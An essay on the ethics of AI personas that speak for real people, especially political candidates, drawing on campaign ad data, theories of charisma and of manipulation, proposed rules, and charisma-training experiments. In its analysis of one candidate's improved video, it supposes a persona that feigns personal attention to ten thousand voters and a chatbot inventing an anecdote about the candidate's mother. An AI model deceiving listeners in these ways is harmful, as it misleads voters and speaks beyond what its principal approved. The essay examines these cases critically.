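# Should an AI persona be allowed to be more charismatic than the person it represents?

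## Personas that speak for real people

A campaign could use AI to make a video in which a candidate who speaks haltingly sounds fluent and warm. The candidate might watch it, agree with every word and approve its release. Some voters would then like the candidate more in the video than they would in person. It is not obvious whether this is worse than hiring a good make-up artist.

The video is a synthetic persona, which is an AI-generated image, voice, video or chatbot that speaks as a particular real person. That person is the persona's principal, the word lawyers and economists use for anyone on whose behalf someone else acts.

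Philosophers write about a related idea, the digital duplicate. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (2025) quotes John Danaher and Sven Nyholm's definition of duplicates as "partial, at least semi-autonomous, digital recreations of real people". Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, use the term for AI models that emulate an individual mind and can reproduce signs of its psychology, values and style of communication. Some personas are also duplicates, but a video that speaks as a candidate from a fixed script is a persona even though it has no autonomy and emulates no mind. A simulation of a long-dead thinker for a university seminar is a duplicate but not a persona, because it carries no message on anyone's behalf.

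An essay in Tech Policy Press, *Deepfakes and Beyond*, sorts all duplicates by whether the person is living or dead and whether the person consented. The question about charisma is hardest when the person is alive and has consented, because consent removes the most familiar objection. Fakes that a campaign makes to harm an opponent therefore fall outside the subject. For example, Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, describes an ad from Ken Paxton's campaign in the 2026 race for a US Senate seat in Texas. In the ad, an AI likeness of Paxton's rival, James Talarico, sits at a desk and rewrites the Book of Genesis. Talarico had made the remarks in the ad, but in other settings. Any problem with the ad is not that it makes Talarico too charismatic.

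*As campaign season gears up, AI-generated ads are everywhere* (Brumfiel, 2026) finds that many candidates use AI to boost their own image as well as to attack their opponents. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted at least 164 US political ads that sponsors had generated or enhanced with AI by early September 2026, up from 33 in May. Sixty-nine percent of them carried no disclaimer about the AI. A month later the count had passed 200, Dale Leal reports, with more than $100 million spent on the ads, out of over $10 billion that campaigns and outside groups had spent on all advertising. These figures measure how common the tools have become, but they combine attacks with self-promotion, so they don't show how many candidates have used AI to improve their own image.

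The boosting is sometimes cartoonish. *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks* (Caldwell, 2026) describes a largely AI-generated video from the campaign of Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, in which Gottheimer's likeness boxes Donald Trump while a narrator recounts the congressman's career. Few viewers will mistake the bout for news footage. The halting candidate's video is harder to judge because nothing in it is implausible, so a viewer can easily take it for a record of how the candidate talks.

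### What a persona can improve

A persona can outdo the person it represents in appearance and voice, in wording, or in availability, and it does so in only some of these ways more often than one might expect.

*Computational Charisma* (Schuller, Amiriparian and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways a machine could produce charismatic speech. The first starts from what researchers and trainers have said about charismatic speakers, for instance that they pause often and lower their tone at the end of a statement, and uses a generative model to give speech those qualities. Style transfer does this to an existing recording. The second is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries variations, such as a lower or higher pitch, and keeps whatever listeners respond to. This method needs no theory of charisma and might find cues that no rhetoric teacher has described. It also selects purely for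 effect on the listener, which matters for any account of manipulation.

A language model can imitate a person's style while giving a better answer than that person would have given. 404 Media reports that in one British experiment, people judged AI imitations of debate answers more authentic than the real speakers' answers.

A chatbot is also more available than the candidate it represents, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once. Jackson and Harper (2025), in *Promise and Peril*, record that three unsuccessful campaigns for the 2024 US presidential election, those of Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters a chatbot avatar of the candidate.

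In the opening example only the delivery is better than the original, since the candidate may well have written the script. A plain text chatbot has no face or voice to improve, but it never gets tired. Some personas combine better delivery, better wording and mass availability, as with the South Korean avatar "AI Yoon". *South Korean president enlists deepfake doppelganger to get youth vote*, in the newsletter FutureParty, suggests that the avatar may be more charming than the real Yoon Suk-yeol. Better delivery may lead a voter to misjudge the candidate's temperament, and better wording may lead the voter to overrate what the candidate knows. When a persona is available to large numbers of people, the candidate hasn't heard, let alone approved, most of what it tells them.

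### What charisma is

The word "charisma" comes from the Greek for a gift of grace. The German sociologist Max Weber borrowed it from religious scholarship to describe an extraordinary power that sets a leader apart. He thought charismatic leaders have "specific gifts of the body and spirit" that most people lack, and that they tend to rise in times of distress, when followers want someone to rescue them.

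This definition is evocative but almost useless for measurement. In *Charisma*, Antonakis, Bastardoz and colleagues (2016) reviewed the research that followed Weber and found that most scholars still defined charisma as an unknown quality or gift, while many defined it by its results, calling leaders charismatic if they had profound effects on followers. The second definition is circular, because if leaders count as charismatic for having followers, researchers cannot then discover that charisma wins followers.

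Antonakis and colleagues define charisma as "values-based, symbolic, and emotion-laden leader signaling". Signalling is a term from economics for visible things that people do partly to communicate. A candidate appeals to a value by calling a school closure a broken promise to children, uses a symbol by describing the empty playground, and conveys emotion by letting anger into their voice. All this counts as charisma even if no listener is moved, and Antonakis and colleagues accept that someone can therefore be charismatic without having any influence. On this definition, we can judge whether a video is more charismatic than the person it represents by comparing the two performances, before knowing how either affects voters.

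This definition leaves out part of what people ordinarily mean by charisma. It doesn't include fluency, and it includes warmth only as displayed emotion. Schuller and colleagues describe a rival model by the psychologist Konstantin Tskhay and co-workers, who asked people how they describe charismatic individuals and reduced the answers to two factors: influence (leading a group, having a presence in a room) and affability (smiling, putting people at ease). Antonakis and colleagues distrust such questionnaires because a rating records the impression a leader has made, which is already an outcome. The objection seems right for research on causes. Still, the halting candidate's video adds mostly fluency and affability, so it may make the candidate much more likeable while adding little charisma in the strict sense. Anyone writing a rule about "charisma" would have to choose which of these it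 covers.

Charisma is also only one way to persuade. Aristotle, whom Antonakis and colleagues treat as a forerunner of the modern idea, advised leaders to show character and defend values, to stir emotion, and to argue well. Charismatic signalling covers the first two, and a sound argument can work without it. The sociologist Amitai Etzioni distinguished power based on threats, rewards and symbols, and only the last is charismatic. So a persona that patiently gives a voter the correct figures on hospital waiting times may persuade a great deal with little or no charisma. More charisma does not guarantee more votes either, because people who reject a charismatic leader's values often loathe the leader as a result. Experiments can measure how much the signals move an audience on average, but whether moving people this way is manipulation depends on which account of manipulation one accepts.

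### Speechwriters, coaches and retouching

People in public life have long tried to seem better than they are. Speechwriters give them lines they could not have written, and make-up, lighting and retouching make them look younger. Organisations with an awkward chief executive hire a spokesperson. Coaches also teach charisma. Schuller and colleagues summarise work by Antonakis and others on twelve charismatic tactics. Nine are verbal, such as metaphors, contrasts and rhetorical questions, and the other three concern delivery (an animated voice, facial expression and gesture). Schuller and colleagues also note that speakers who learn a "charismatic voice" sound charismatic to listeners, even though their personalities have not changed. Hardly anybody wants to outlaw these practices, whether or not they are deceptive.

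These aids work in different ways, and the differences help show what AI adds. Coaching changes the principal, so a candidate who has learned to pause and tell a story takes that skill into office, and voters who responded to it get what they saw. A speechwriter changes the words, but the candidate still has to deliver them, and the audience can see how naturally they come. A spokesperson may be far more charming than the boss but is visibly someone else, so listeners can credit the charm to the right person.

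A synthetic persona uses the principal's face to pass off a spokesperson's skill as the principal's own, and listeners have no way to tell whose skill they are responding to. This is effective because of the fundamental attribution error, people's tendency to explain behavior by character more readily than by circumstances. Schuller and colleagues point out that builders of charismatic machines can exploit this bias. When a persona represents a political candidate, the audience attributes its warmth to the candidate, who may not have it and who, if elected, will hold the office.

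Retouching is the closest older practice, since a retouched portrait also falsifies a person's own face, but a portrait is silent and still. Video editing raises a fair objection to drawing a line between editing and AI. A halting speaker can record forty takes, and an editor can stitch the best seconds of each into a fluent minute that never took place. Television advertising has worked this way for decades. A defender of the line can reply that the candidate did speak every fragment, so the result is at least a selection from real behaviour. I doubt a voter would care much about that difference, and the defender probably has to argue from the scale and ease of AI instead.

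Those are real differences. A candidate spends an afternoon recording forty takes to get one minute of film. A persona can produce a new minute on demand, answering a question nobody has asked before, and can do so for every voter at once without the candidate present.

John Antonakis now argues that charisma is a costly signal. The University of Lausanne's announcement of a talk, *Charisma is a costly signal*, describes it as a skill that is difficult to emulate. If only able people can manage it, listeners learn something true about a speaker from it, much as an employer learns something from a hard degree. AI would let anybody send the signal with almost no effort, so it would stop being informative. The premise that charisma indicates ability is open to dispute. The 2016 review by Antonakis and colleagues does not assume that the signals are accurate and leaves open whether charisma goes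 along with ability. Tskhay's group found no link between either of their two factors of charisma and scores on a standard intelligence test, though they measured charisma with the kind of questionnaire that Antonakis rejects. If charisma is a poor guide to competence, a persona destroys little information, and it may even win a fairer hearing for a capable person who speaks badly.

People can also find out that the person falls short of the persona. Leaders who signal what they cannot deliver lose credibility in the long run, according to the 2016 review, and a candidate with a charismatic persona still has to appear at debates. A voter who meets only the persona and votes within the month is less likely to find out.

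### Five possible rules

Lawmakers, companies and campaigns could answer the question in at least five ways:

- No limit beyond consent: once the principal agrees, the persona may be as charming as its makers can manage.
- The parity rule: a persona may be no more charismatic than its principal.
- A duty of fidelity: a persona may speak better than its principal, but may say and promise only what the principal holds and would stand by.
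- Disclosure: a persona may have any degree of charisma if listeners know that it is an AI or, in a more demanding version, know what it is trying to achieve.
- A ban: nobody may use a synthetic persona in a given setting, such as an election, even with the principal's consent.

The consent rule and the duty of fidelity both allow the halting candidate's video. The disclosure rule allows it if it is properly labeled, and a ban forbids it. The parity rule forbids it if that rule covers fluency and warmth.

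Consent protects the person being represented, but voters have no part in that agreement. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* notes that consent to one use of a digital duplicate, whether private or commercial, may not cover another. Danaher and Nyholm include both consent and transparency among their five conditions for a permissible duplicate.

The parity rule addresses the worry about charm most directly, but it needs a baseline, because a candidate speaks differently on a bad morning, on the best day of the campaign and after six months of coaching. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a conceptual paper on AI personality clones, describes a good clone as one that differs from the original in the way the original would have differed from itself, with "same climate, different weather". By that standard, a persona could show the candidate on a good day, but not with a temperament the candidate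 never has. Telling the two apart in a particular video would still take somebody who knows the candidate well.

Under the third rule, fidelity covers positions and promises but not temperament. It is easy to check in a one-minute script, which the candidate can read before release, but much harder to check in a chatbot that improvises.

How well disclosure works depends heavily on how it is done. Schuller and colleagues want a charismatic AI to disclose that it is artificial where users will see it, not in the small print. In Paxton's ad, the notice appeared twenty seconds in, at the bottom of the screen. Even a prominent label would tell the halting candidate's voters only that the campaign used AI, not that the candidate speaks haltingly.

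## When influence becomes manipulation

Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) begins with a man called Irving who wants to change the mind of a woman called Tonya. He has tried giving her reasons, without success. Noggle lists ten things Irving might do next. The first is to charm Tonya into wanting to please him, and others include nagging her and making her doubt her own judgement.

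Charm is a standard example of manipulation, and Noggle (2025), in *Manipulation*, groups flattery and charm offensives with gaslighting. Yet hardly anyone thinks charming people manipulate everyone they meet. Irving might charm Tonya by being good company or by pretending to love opera. A theory of manipulation should explain why the pretence is worse, and that explanation bears on whether the halting candidate's video is more like make-up or a trick.

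Philosophers usually place manipulation somewhere between rational persuasion and coercion, and few of them think it is always wrong. In one version of Noggle's story, Irving is interrogating Tonya to find a bomb she has hidden in a city, and it would be strange to blame him for manipulating her emotions. A common view is that manipulation is wrong unless something defeats or outweighs the presumption against it. So if a persona manipulates voters, the campaign owes them a justification, and wanting to win is a weak one.

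### Hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence. They accept that all decisions are influenced by something. But people who know that someone is trying to influence them can take that into account, so the decision is still their own. They can't do this when the influence is hidden.

Susser and colleagues illustrate the point with martinis. Suppose you love martinis but shouldn't drink, and your friends put the finest ones in front of you to tempt you. You know what they are doing, so if you give in, you have made a bad choice, but nobody has manipulated you. Now suppose that other friends know you worry about your weight and quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You decide not to drink, which you agree is the better choice. Susser and colleagues say that these friends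 have manipulated you. You could easily be annoyed to find out, and their account explains why, even though the friends' influence was good for you.

But some manipulation happens openly. In *(Online) manipulation*, Klenk (2021) borrows a case from the philosopher Anne Barnhill, in which Janice has booked a trip to New York that her father thinks is dangerous. He tells her repeatedly that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels terrible and cancels. Janice may know exactly what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that in such cases the target either couldn't resist, which makes it coercion, or could have resisted and acted on a bad reason. That seems strained, since most people would say that Janice's father manipulated her, not that he coerced her.

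Klenk also objects that the account makes manipulation depend on the wrong facts. If a car salesman plays on a buyer's pride and the buyer sees through it, the account implies that no manipulation occurred, even though the salesman did just what he would have done to a more gullible buyer. Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation requires success, but for practical purposes they focus on "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. Klenk's objection therefore matters less to rule-makers, who would want to regulate the practice anyway.

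It is also hard to say exactly what has to be hidden. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them work. Susser and colleagues say no, because smokers can guess roughly why the pictures are there. They count an influence as hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can usually rely on. Smokers would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to introduce the warnings in order to move people from smoking to drinking.

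On this account, the first campaigns to use personas more charismatic than their candidates do something worse than the last to do so. People who watch a video of a candidate talking assume that the candidate talks like that. This assumption has been fairly safe for as long as there has been film, and a campaign exploits it by using a more charismatic persona. If every campaign used personas and every voter knew it, the assumption would no longer be reliable, and the same video would mislead voters much less.

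### Mistakes

Noggle thinks the problem is what the influence does to the target's mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he recounts his 1996 proposal that beliefs, desires and emotions have ideals. A belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters most to the choice at hand. Manipulating someone means trying to make them fall short of these ideals. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy.

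Nagging is a counterexample. A teenager who nags for a new phone deceives nobody, and the parent who finally buys it may have no false belief or misplaced emotion. In his 2025 book, Noggle answers that the parent acts akratically, against their better judgement, and that this is also a mistake. His revised theory, the Mistake Account, defines manipulation as influence that works by inducing either kind of mistake. Nagging probably doesn't always work through weakness of will, though, since a parent could sensibly decide that peace and quiet is worth the price of a phone. The calorie articles are also awkward for Noggle, because they leave the reader with true beliefs and a better decision.

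One advantage of Noggle's approach is that it doesn't condemn all appeals to emotion. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) compares the 1964 "Daisy" advertisement with Winston Churchill's wartime speeches. In the advertisement, a small child counts flowers, a nuclear bomb goes off, and a voice insinuates that Barry Goldwater would probably start a nuclear war. Churchill also tried to stir people's feelings, but it seems wrong to call his speeches manipulative. A defender of Noggle's view can say that fear and resolve were appropriate in 1940, whereas the fear in the advertisement was out of proportion to anything Goldwater was likely to do.

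Noggle also describes a test by the political theorist Keith Dowding that applies to warmth. Under this test, an appeal to emotion is free of manipulation only if the speaker genuinely feels the emotions they express and was moved by the same thing that moves the listener. Software presumably feels nothing, so the emotion would have to be the principal's. Suppose a candidate is distressed by the closure of a hospital but has a face that barely moves. A persona that looks distressed would convey a real feeling better than the candidate can. If the candidate has never thought about the hospital, the same video fails the test. Dowding's rule seems right in both cases, but nobody outside the campaign could tell them apart.

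Philosophers who hold views like Noggle's also disagree about whose standards count. Some say manipulators must themselves regard the belief or emotion as faulty, and others say it only has to be faulty in fact. Noggle points out that dozens of people may work on one campaign advertisement, so it is unclear whose attitude counts. A consultant might believe the candidate is warm underneath, while the candidate knows this is false and approves the video anyway.

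### Reflection and carelessness

Sunstein (2016), in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation*, calls a statement or action manipulative if it doesn't "sufficiently engage or appeal to" people's capacity for reflective and deliberative choice. He objects that such influence insults people's dignity and autonomy and may lead them to serve the manipulator's welfare instead of their own. A company that buries a costly term in the fine print is a clear case, because customers never get to think about it. In the *Epilogue* to a 2025 book on manipulation, Sunstein writes that deepfakes are often manipulative.

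A smart suit is the obvious counterexample to Sunstein's definition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, dressing up for one interview gives the employer almost no rational basis for judging what the applicant is like day to day. The suit influences the employer without engaging much reflection, but it would be odd to call it manipulation. Sunstein can answer that an interview still allows enough reflection, but then his definition depends largely on what counts as "sufficiently" engaging it. Susser and colleagues press this point using Sunstein's view that manipulating a kidnapper to rescue the victim can be justified. If the trick is justified, it seems to have engaged the kidnapper's powers of reflection as much as it needed to, so by Sunstein's definition it wasn't manipulation.

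Klenk defines manipulation as trying to get someone to do, think or feel something by a method chosen without caring whether it reveals to that person any reasons for doing so. His example is Zaire, who works in online marketing and is about to turn thirty. She starts seeing advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly why she is seeing them and does her best to ignore them, but she begins to doubt her decision not to have children. Nothing about the influence is hidden, but the advertisers don't care whether they are showing her a reason to have a child.

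Klenk's definition is useful for thinking about machines, such as the self-adjusting synthetic voice that Schuller and colleagues described, which keeps whatever listeners respond to. Susser and colleagues say that manipulation has to be intentional, and it is hard to find an intention to hide anything in that process. Under Klenk's definition, the process counts as manipulation if the people who run the system set it to find what works and didn't care why it works.

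Klenk's definition has the drawback of being very broad. He accepts that parents manipulate young children when they choose whatever works, and he suspects that this is often permissible. Anyone who uses his definition to object to a persona therefore still has to show that the carelessness is wrong in that case. The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't inherently bad, because it helps people get along. He also denies that a sharp boundary separates it from innocent influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article explains his theory, an influence can have more or fewer of the typical features of manipulation, such as exploiting a weakness or lacking transparency.

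### A character that belongs to nobody

Aristotle thought that a speaker's character is a legitimate means of persuasion and perhaps the strongest. In the *Rhetoric* he reasons that we believe decent people more readily than others, most of all on questions that leave room for doubt. Elections raise many such questions, and a voter who can't judge a plan for the hospitals may sensibly ask whether the candidate seems like someone who would try to get it right. Aristotle held that this impression should come from the speech itself, not the speaker's reputation, and that it depends on whether the speaker seems to have good sense, virtue and goodwill towards the audience.

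If Aristotle is right, charm can be a kind of evidence, so it is a mistake to contrast it with reasons. But a persona's apparent character belongs to nobody. When a candidate smiles kindly in a live speech, the smile is weak evidence of kindness, because kind people tend to smile like that, though actors can too. If software added the smile, it is no evidence of kindness, because the software would have added it for anyone who paid.

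This reply applies to some parts of the video more than others. Litigants in ancient Athens had to speak for themselves in court, but many bought their speeches from professionals such as Lysias, who was known for suiting a speech to the client's character. A candidate who writes their own script shows their own good sense, whoever or whatever reads it out. But an audience judges goodwill largely from the speaker's manner, which the software supplies. If a chatbot composes its own answers, the good sense may not be the candidate's either.

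### The ethics of duplicates

Philosophers who write about digital duplicates start from the person whom somebody copies. In *The ethics of personalised digital duplicates* (2024), John Danaher and Sven Nyholm propose conditions under which it is permissible to make and use a duplicate:

- the person gives informed consent to its creation and continuing use;
- it does at least some good;
- its makers are open about what it is with the people who deal with it;
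- they take suitable steps to reduce harms and risks;
- the setting isn't one that calls for the real person's presence.

The halting candidate's video can meet all five conditions with an identity label, which discloses only that the video is AI-generated. None of the conditions limits how much better a duplicate may be than the original, though the one about presence comes closest. It seems reasonable for a persona to read out a policy statement on a website, and much less reasonable for one to take the candidate's place at a public meeting where people have come to judge the candidate. Campaign videos fall somewhere in between, and Danaher and Nyholm's principle doesn't settle whether using a persona in them is reasonable.

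Adrienne de Ruiter (2021), in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes*, argues that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. Whether one is wrong depends on whether the person shown would object to the portrayal, whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. For de Ruiter, the distinctive wrong is portraying people in ways they would be unwilling to accept, because a person's face and voice are so closely tied to their identity. A candidate who has approved a flattering video of themselves has not suffered this wrong. If the video is objectionable, it is because of deception and intent, which the theories of manipulation try to explain.

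### One candidate, five improvements

Suppose the halting candidate records a statement about hospital waiting times, and the campaign improves it with AI in five stages. It mentions none of the changes to voters. Whether it has manipulated them depends on the account:

| Improvement | Hidden influence (Susser and colleagues) | Induced mistake (Noggle) | Too little reflection (Sunstein) | Carelessness (Klenk) |
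|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background noise removed | No | No | No | No |
| The candidate's own words, delivered fluently | Yes, mildly | Partly | No | Depends on the motive |
| A warmer face and voice | Yes | Yes, unless the candidate is that warm | Arguable | Usually |
| Apparent personal attention to 10,000 voters | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An invented anecdote | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not always |

When a campaign removes traffic noise from a recording, viewers don't notice, so in a literal sense the influence is hidden. But people expect campaigns to clean up their sound, and the change makes the argument easier to hear.

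The accounts begin to disagree about fluency. Susser and colleagues have grounds to object, because viewers will assume that the candidate talks this way. On Noggle's account the change does some good and some harm. Viewers form a false belief about the candidate's speech, but they also stop attending to the pauses, which have nothing to do with hospitals, so their attention is closer to the ideal. Sunstein has little reason to object, because people can reflect on a fluent argument at least as well as on a halting one. For Klenk it depends on whether the campaign wanted people to follow the argument or kept the fluent version only because it scored better in a test.

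Making the face and voice warmer changes what voters believe about the candidate's temperament and how they feel about the candidate, but it adds nothing to the argument about hospitals. Noggle would object if the candidate is actually cold, and Dowding would object if the concern on the screen isn't real. Sunstein's position is the least clear of the four, because live politicians also win people over without much reflection. If the persona doesn't engage reflection sufficiently, it is hard to see how an ordinary rally does. A defender of the persona could argue that the candidate is warm in private and stiff only on camera, so the improved version misleads people less than the raw recording. That may well be true of some candidates, but every campaign would say it.

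Next, the software telephones ten thousand voters in the candidate's voice. It greets them by name, mentions their neighbourhood clinic and says it has been thinking about their situation. Voters feel grateful because they believe a busy person has made time for them. The belief is false and the gratitude is misplaced, so this is a mistake in Noggle's sense, and people who feel they owe someone a favour are not in the best position to reflect. Susser and colleagues would be especially concerned because the calls are targeted, which they treat as aggravating. The persona could also give voters information without the show of attention. If it tells a voter when the clinic will reopen, it gives them a reason, and Klenk would have no objection to that part of the call.

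Labeling the caller as software removes the false belief that the candidate is on the phone, but people may still not know the campaign's purpose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) found that a notice halved a chatbot's persuasive effect when it included the bot's aim and instructions, but not when it only identified the bot as an AI.

Finally, the persona describes a night that the candidate's mother spent on a trolley in a hospital corridor, and there was no such night. This is a lie that a speechwriter could have made up without AI, but it is still a difficult case for Klenk's definition. If the campaign invented the story to make accurate figures about waiting times more vivid, it did care about showing voters a real reason, so by the letter of the definition it may not have manipulated them. Carelessness therefore seems to be only one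 of the ways to manipulate people. De Ruiter's distinctive wrong can also return here, because if a chatbot made up the story on its own, a candidate who had happily agreed to the persona might be appalled by what it said.

Barnhill, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article, suggests that in applied ethics, defining manipulation often matters less than finding the feature that prompted the accusation and asking whether it is a problem. With the warmer face, that feature is the false evidence voters receive about someone they may elect, which is also the main argument for the parity rule.

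### The parity rule

Voters choose a person as well as a programme. Manifestos don't cover much of what an officeholder will face in the next four years, so it makes sense to look for signs of patience, nerve or kindness, and most people look for them in a candidate's manner. Looks and voice do sway votes. Manner is also part of the job, since a mayor may have to calm a frightened town after a flood and can't send the persona to do it. Under the parity rule, voters can keep using this evidence.

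The rule could also prevent an arms race. Once one campaign makes its candidate's persona warmer, rivals that don't do the same are at a disadvantage. Eventually every candidate would seem equally warm on screen, and voters would learn nothing from that warmth. Campaigns might all prefer the rule, as long as it bound their opponents too. Susser and colleagues think people need more protection from interference when they make political decisions than when they shop, which is a reason to be especially strict about campaigns.

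This argument is weaker if charisma is a poor guide to ability, because an unimproved recording can then mislead voters too, although nobody intends it to. A defender of parity can reply that voters know how to discount nerves but can't discount an improvement they don't know about. This is probably true of voters who are paying attention.

One stronger objection is that parity preserves natural advantages. A candidate born with a beautiful voice could use it in every video, while one with a flat voice couldn't replace it. Coaching would still be legal and would raise the limit, so candidates who can afford six months of lessons would be allowed a more charming persona than those who can't. Coached candidates do keep the skill once they are in office, but that doesn't make the rule fairer to people who can't pay for lessons.

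The rule is also hard on candidates with disabilities. Applied literally, it would allow a candidate who stammers to use a synthetic voice only if the voice stammered too, and it would raise doubts about systems that restore speech to people who have lost it. Lawmakers could make an exception for disability, but they would then have to decide when hesitant speech counts as one, and some candidates might need a doctor's letter before they could use a fluent synthetic voice in a video.

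Accent is more difficult because it isn't an impairment, so there is nothing to exempt. If listeners are prejudiced against an accent, they will rate its speakers as less charismatic, and a regulator who set the limit by such ratings would turn the prejudice into law. But replacing the candidate's accent with a more prestigious one would give in to the prejudice and conceal where the candidate comes from, which some voters have good reasons to care about.

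There is also no agreed measure of charisma. The halting candidate's video might pass if a regulator counted charismatic signals, as Antonakis and colleagues would, and fail if it asked people for their impressions, as Tskhay's group did. Campaigns would also have a strong incentive to submit their candidate's best recording as the baseline. Even a good measure would have to produce results within days, because a ruling after the vote would be of little use.

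But the most serious objection is that the rule targets the wrong behavior. A persona as dull as its principal could telephone ten thousand people and pretend to have been thinking about each of them. It could tell the story about the hospital corridor in a monotone. Neither would clearly break a rule about charisma, yet these two changes come closest to being manipulative on every account of manipulation. Meanwhile, the rule might forbid fluent delivery of the candidate's own words, the change that most helps people follow the argument.

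The argument from evidence doesn't require limiting the persona's charm, because voters lose the evidence only if they mistake the persona's manner for the candidate's own or never see the candidate without it. Rules could require a campaign to publish an unedited recording of the candidate alongside the persona, or to say plainly that the candidate doesn't speak like the persona. Few voters would watch the recording, but journalists and other campaigns would.

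## What a more charismatic speech does to listeners

A limit on charisma is worth having only if extra charisma changes what listeners think or do. John Antonakis and colleagues have tested this by having the same speaker present the same message in a plainer way and a more charismatic way. The comparison is nearly the same for the halting candidate's video, except that the speakers in these experiments were human.

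### Twelve tactics

Suppose the candidate's script contains this sentence: "If elected, I will recruit more nurses in order to reduce hospital waiting times." A speechwriter or a language model could turn it into something like this:

> How long should a woman of eighty wait for a new hip? Mrs Okafor has waited eleven months. She doesn't need another report. She needs a nurse, a bed and a date. You are tired of hearing that this is nobody's fault, and so am I. The roof is leaking, and every year the county buys another bucket. It is wrong to leave people in pain. By next winter, nobody here will wait more than ten weeks. This town built its hospital in two years, and it can staff it in one.

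The new version uses all nine verbal tactics that Antonakis, Fenley and Liechti collected from earlier research in *Can Charisma Be Taught?* (2011). It opens with a rhetorical question, which makes listeners want the answer. The anecdote about Mrs Okafor is easy to remember and lets people identify with her. The speech contrasts the report with the nurse, and the three-part list "a nurse, a bed and a date" gives an impression of completeness. The speaker then voices what the audience already feels, simplifies the problem with a metaphor, states a moral conviction, sets an ambitious goal and expresses confidence that the town can reach it. The other three tactics are about delivery. A speaker might slow down at "eleven months", let some anger show in their face and count off the nurse, the bed and the date on their fingers.

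Some of these changes go beyond style. The new sentence replaces a promise of more nurses with a promise of a ten-week limit by next winter, and it adds the claim that Mrs Okafor exists. Under a duty of fidelity, a campaign could add the metaphor and the question freely, but the candidate would have to check the anecdote and commit to the goal.

Using more of the tactics does not always make a speech better. In 2010 Phil Davison, who wanted the Republican nomination for treasurer of Stark County, Ohio, gave a speech that used many of them with so much emotion that news reports called it "crazed" and "bizarre". Antonakis and his co-authors show it to students as an example of what not to do.

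### Training managers and students

*Can Charisma Be Taught?* reports two experiments. In one, 34 middle managers at a large Swiss company volunteered for training, and the researchers randomly chose half of them to be trained first. That half attended a five-hour workshop with film scenes and feedback, studied speeches by Martin Luther King and Jesse Jackson, and wrote a plan for becoming more charismatic. About ten bosses, peers and subordinates, who didn't know about the training, rated each manager a month before the workshop and again three months after it.

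On a scale from 0 to 4, the trained managers' ratings rose from 2.45 to 3.00. The ratings of managers still waiting for their workshop also rose, from 2.49 to 2.89, perhaps because they knew their colleagues would rate them again. The researchers had also changed the rating scale between the two rounds, which could have raised both groups' ratings. The training therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the trained managers' gain, and its effect is statistically significant only after adjusting for each manager's earlier score.

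The other experiment gave a clearer result. Forty-one MBA students recorded a four-minute speech defending a painful decision to their staff, took about 20 hours of classes on the tactics, and recorded the speech again six weeks later. They wore the same clothes and had to keep the same decisions. Coders found 24 percent of the twelve tactics in the average first speech and 48 percent in the average second one. The speeches were then rated by 135 students, none of whom saw the same speaker twice. They found speakers who used more tactics more leader-like, likeable, trustworthy and competent. The effect on perceived competence was nearly as large as the effect on seeming like a leader, although the decisions hadn't changed.

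This second experiment had no control group. General speaking skills, which the course didn't teach, also improved, so the researchers used that improvement to estimate how much of the gain came from practice alone. Subtracting it cut the estimated effect of the training on the tactics from 0.57 to 0.35 on a standardised scale. The training raised charisma by an average of 0.62 standard deviations across both experiments, which is conventionally a medium effect. FORRT's *Can Charisma Be Taught?*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one replication, by Klüser and colleagues in 2026, and classes its outcome as mixed. Training again increased the use of the tactics and generally improved followers' opinions, but not on every measure.

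Some of the MBA students felt inauthentic when they started using the tactics, but none of the raters suspected that a speaker was putting on an act. This counts against the idea that audiences can see through a performance, whether a human or a machine gives it.

### Stuffing envelopes for a hospital

People may rate a speech highly without acting on it. *Just Words?* (Antonakis, d'Adda and colleagues, 2021) measured behaviour in a real job. In November 2013 Birmingham Children's Hospital needed about 30,000 fundraising letters to help families spend Christmas together. A temporary employment agency hired 120 workers to prepare them, and 106 did the work. None of them knew that the job was also an experiment.

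The workers came to the agency in small groups for instructions, heard an actor speak for five minutes about why the job mattered, and took the materials home. The researchers randomly assigned each group to one of three conditions. Some workers heard a standard speech and received a flat £28.40. Others received the same pay but heard a charismatic version of the speech. The rest heard the standard speech and earned an extra 12 pence for every envelope beyond 220.

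The standard speech was decent. It gave much the same information as the charismatic one, but used 16 verbal tactics in 41 sentences, while the charismatic one used 44 in 48. In the charismatic speech, Mike called each letter a child's "ticket" to Christmas. To show that small efforts matter, he told a story about a girl who throws stranded starfish back into the sea one at a time, whereas the standard speech just said that every letter helps.

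Workers who heard the standard speech returned an average of 231 envelopes. The charismatic speech raised this by 17 percent to 271, about as much as the bonus, which raised it to 278. The work was no sloppier. The researchers calculated that the hospital could have spent up to about £540 on improving the speech without raising the total cost of the campaign.

The result is less secure than it sounds, because there were only 41 workers in the charismatic group and 35 in the standard group. The main test gives p = 0.04, meaning that a gap this large would turn up about one time in 25 if the speeches worked equally well. The p-value rises to 0.056 after adjusting for workers hearing the speech in groups, and to 0.071 after controlling for age and sex. But five people quit after the session, none from the charismatic group, and counting them as having stuffed no envelopes makes the effect larger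 and much more certain.

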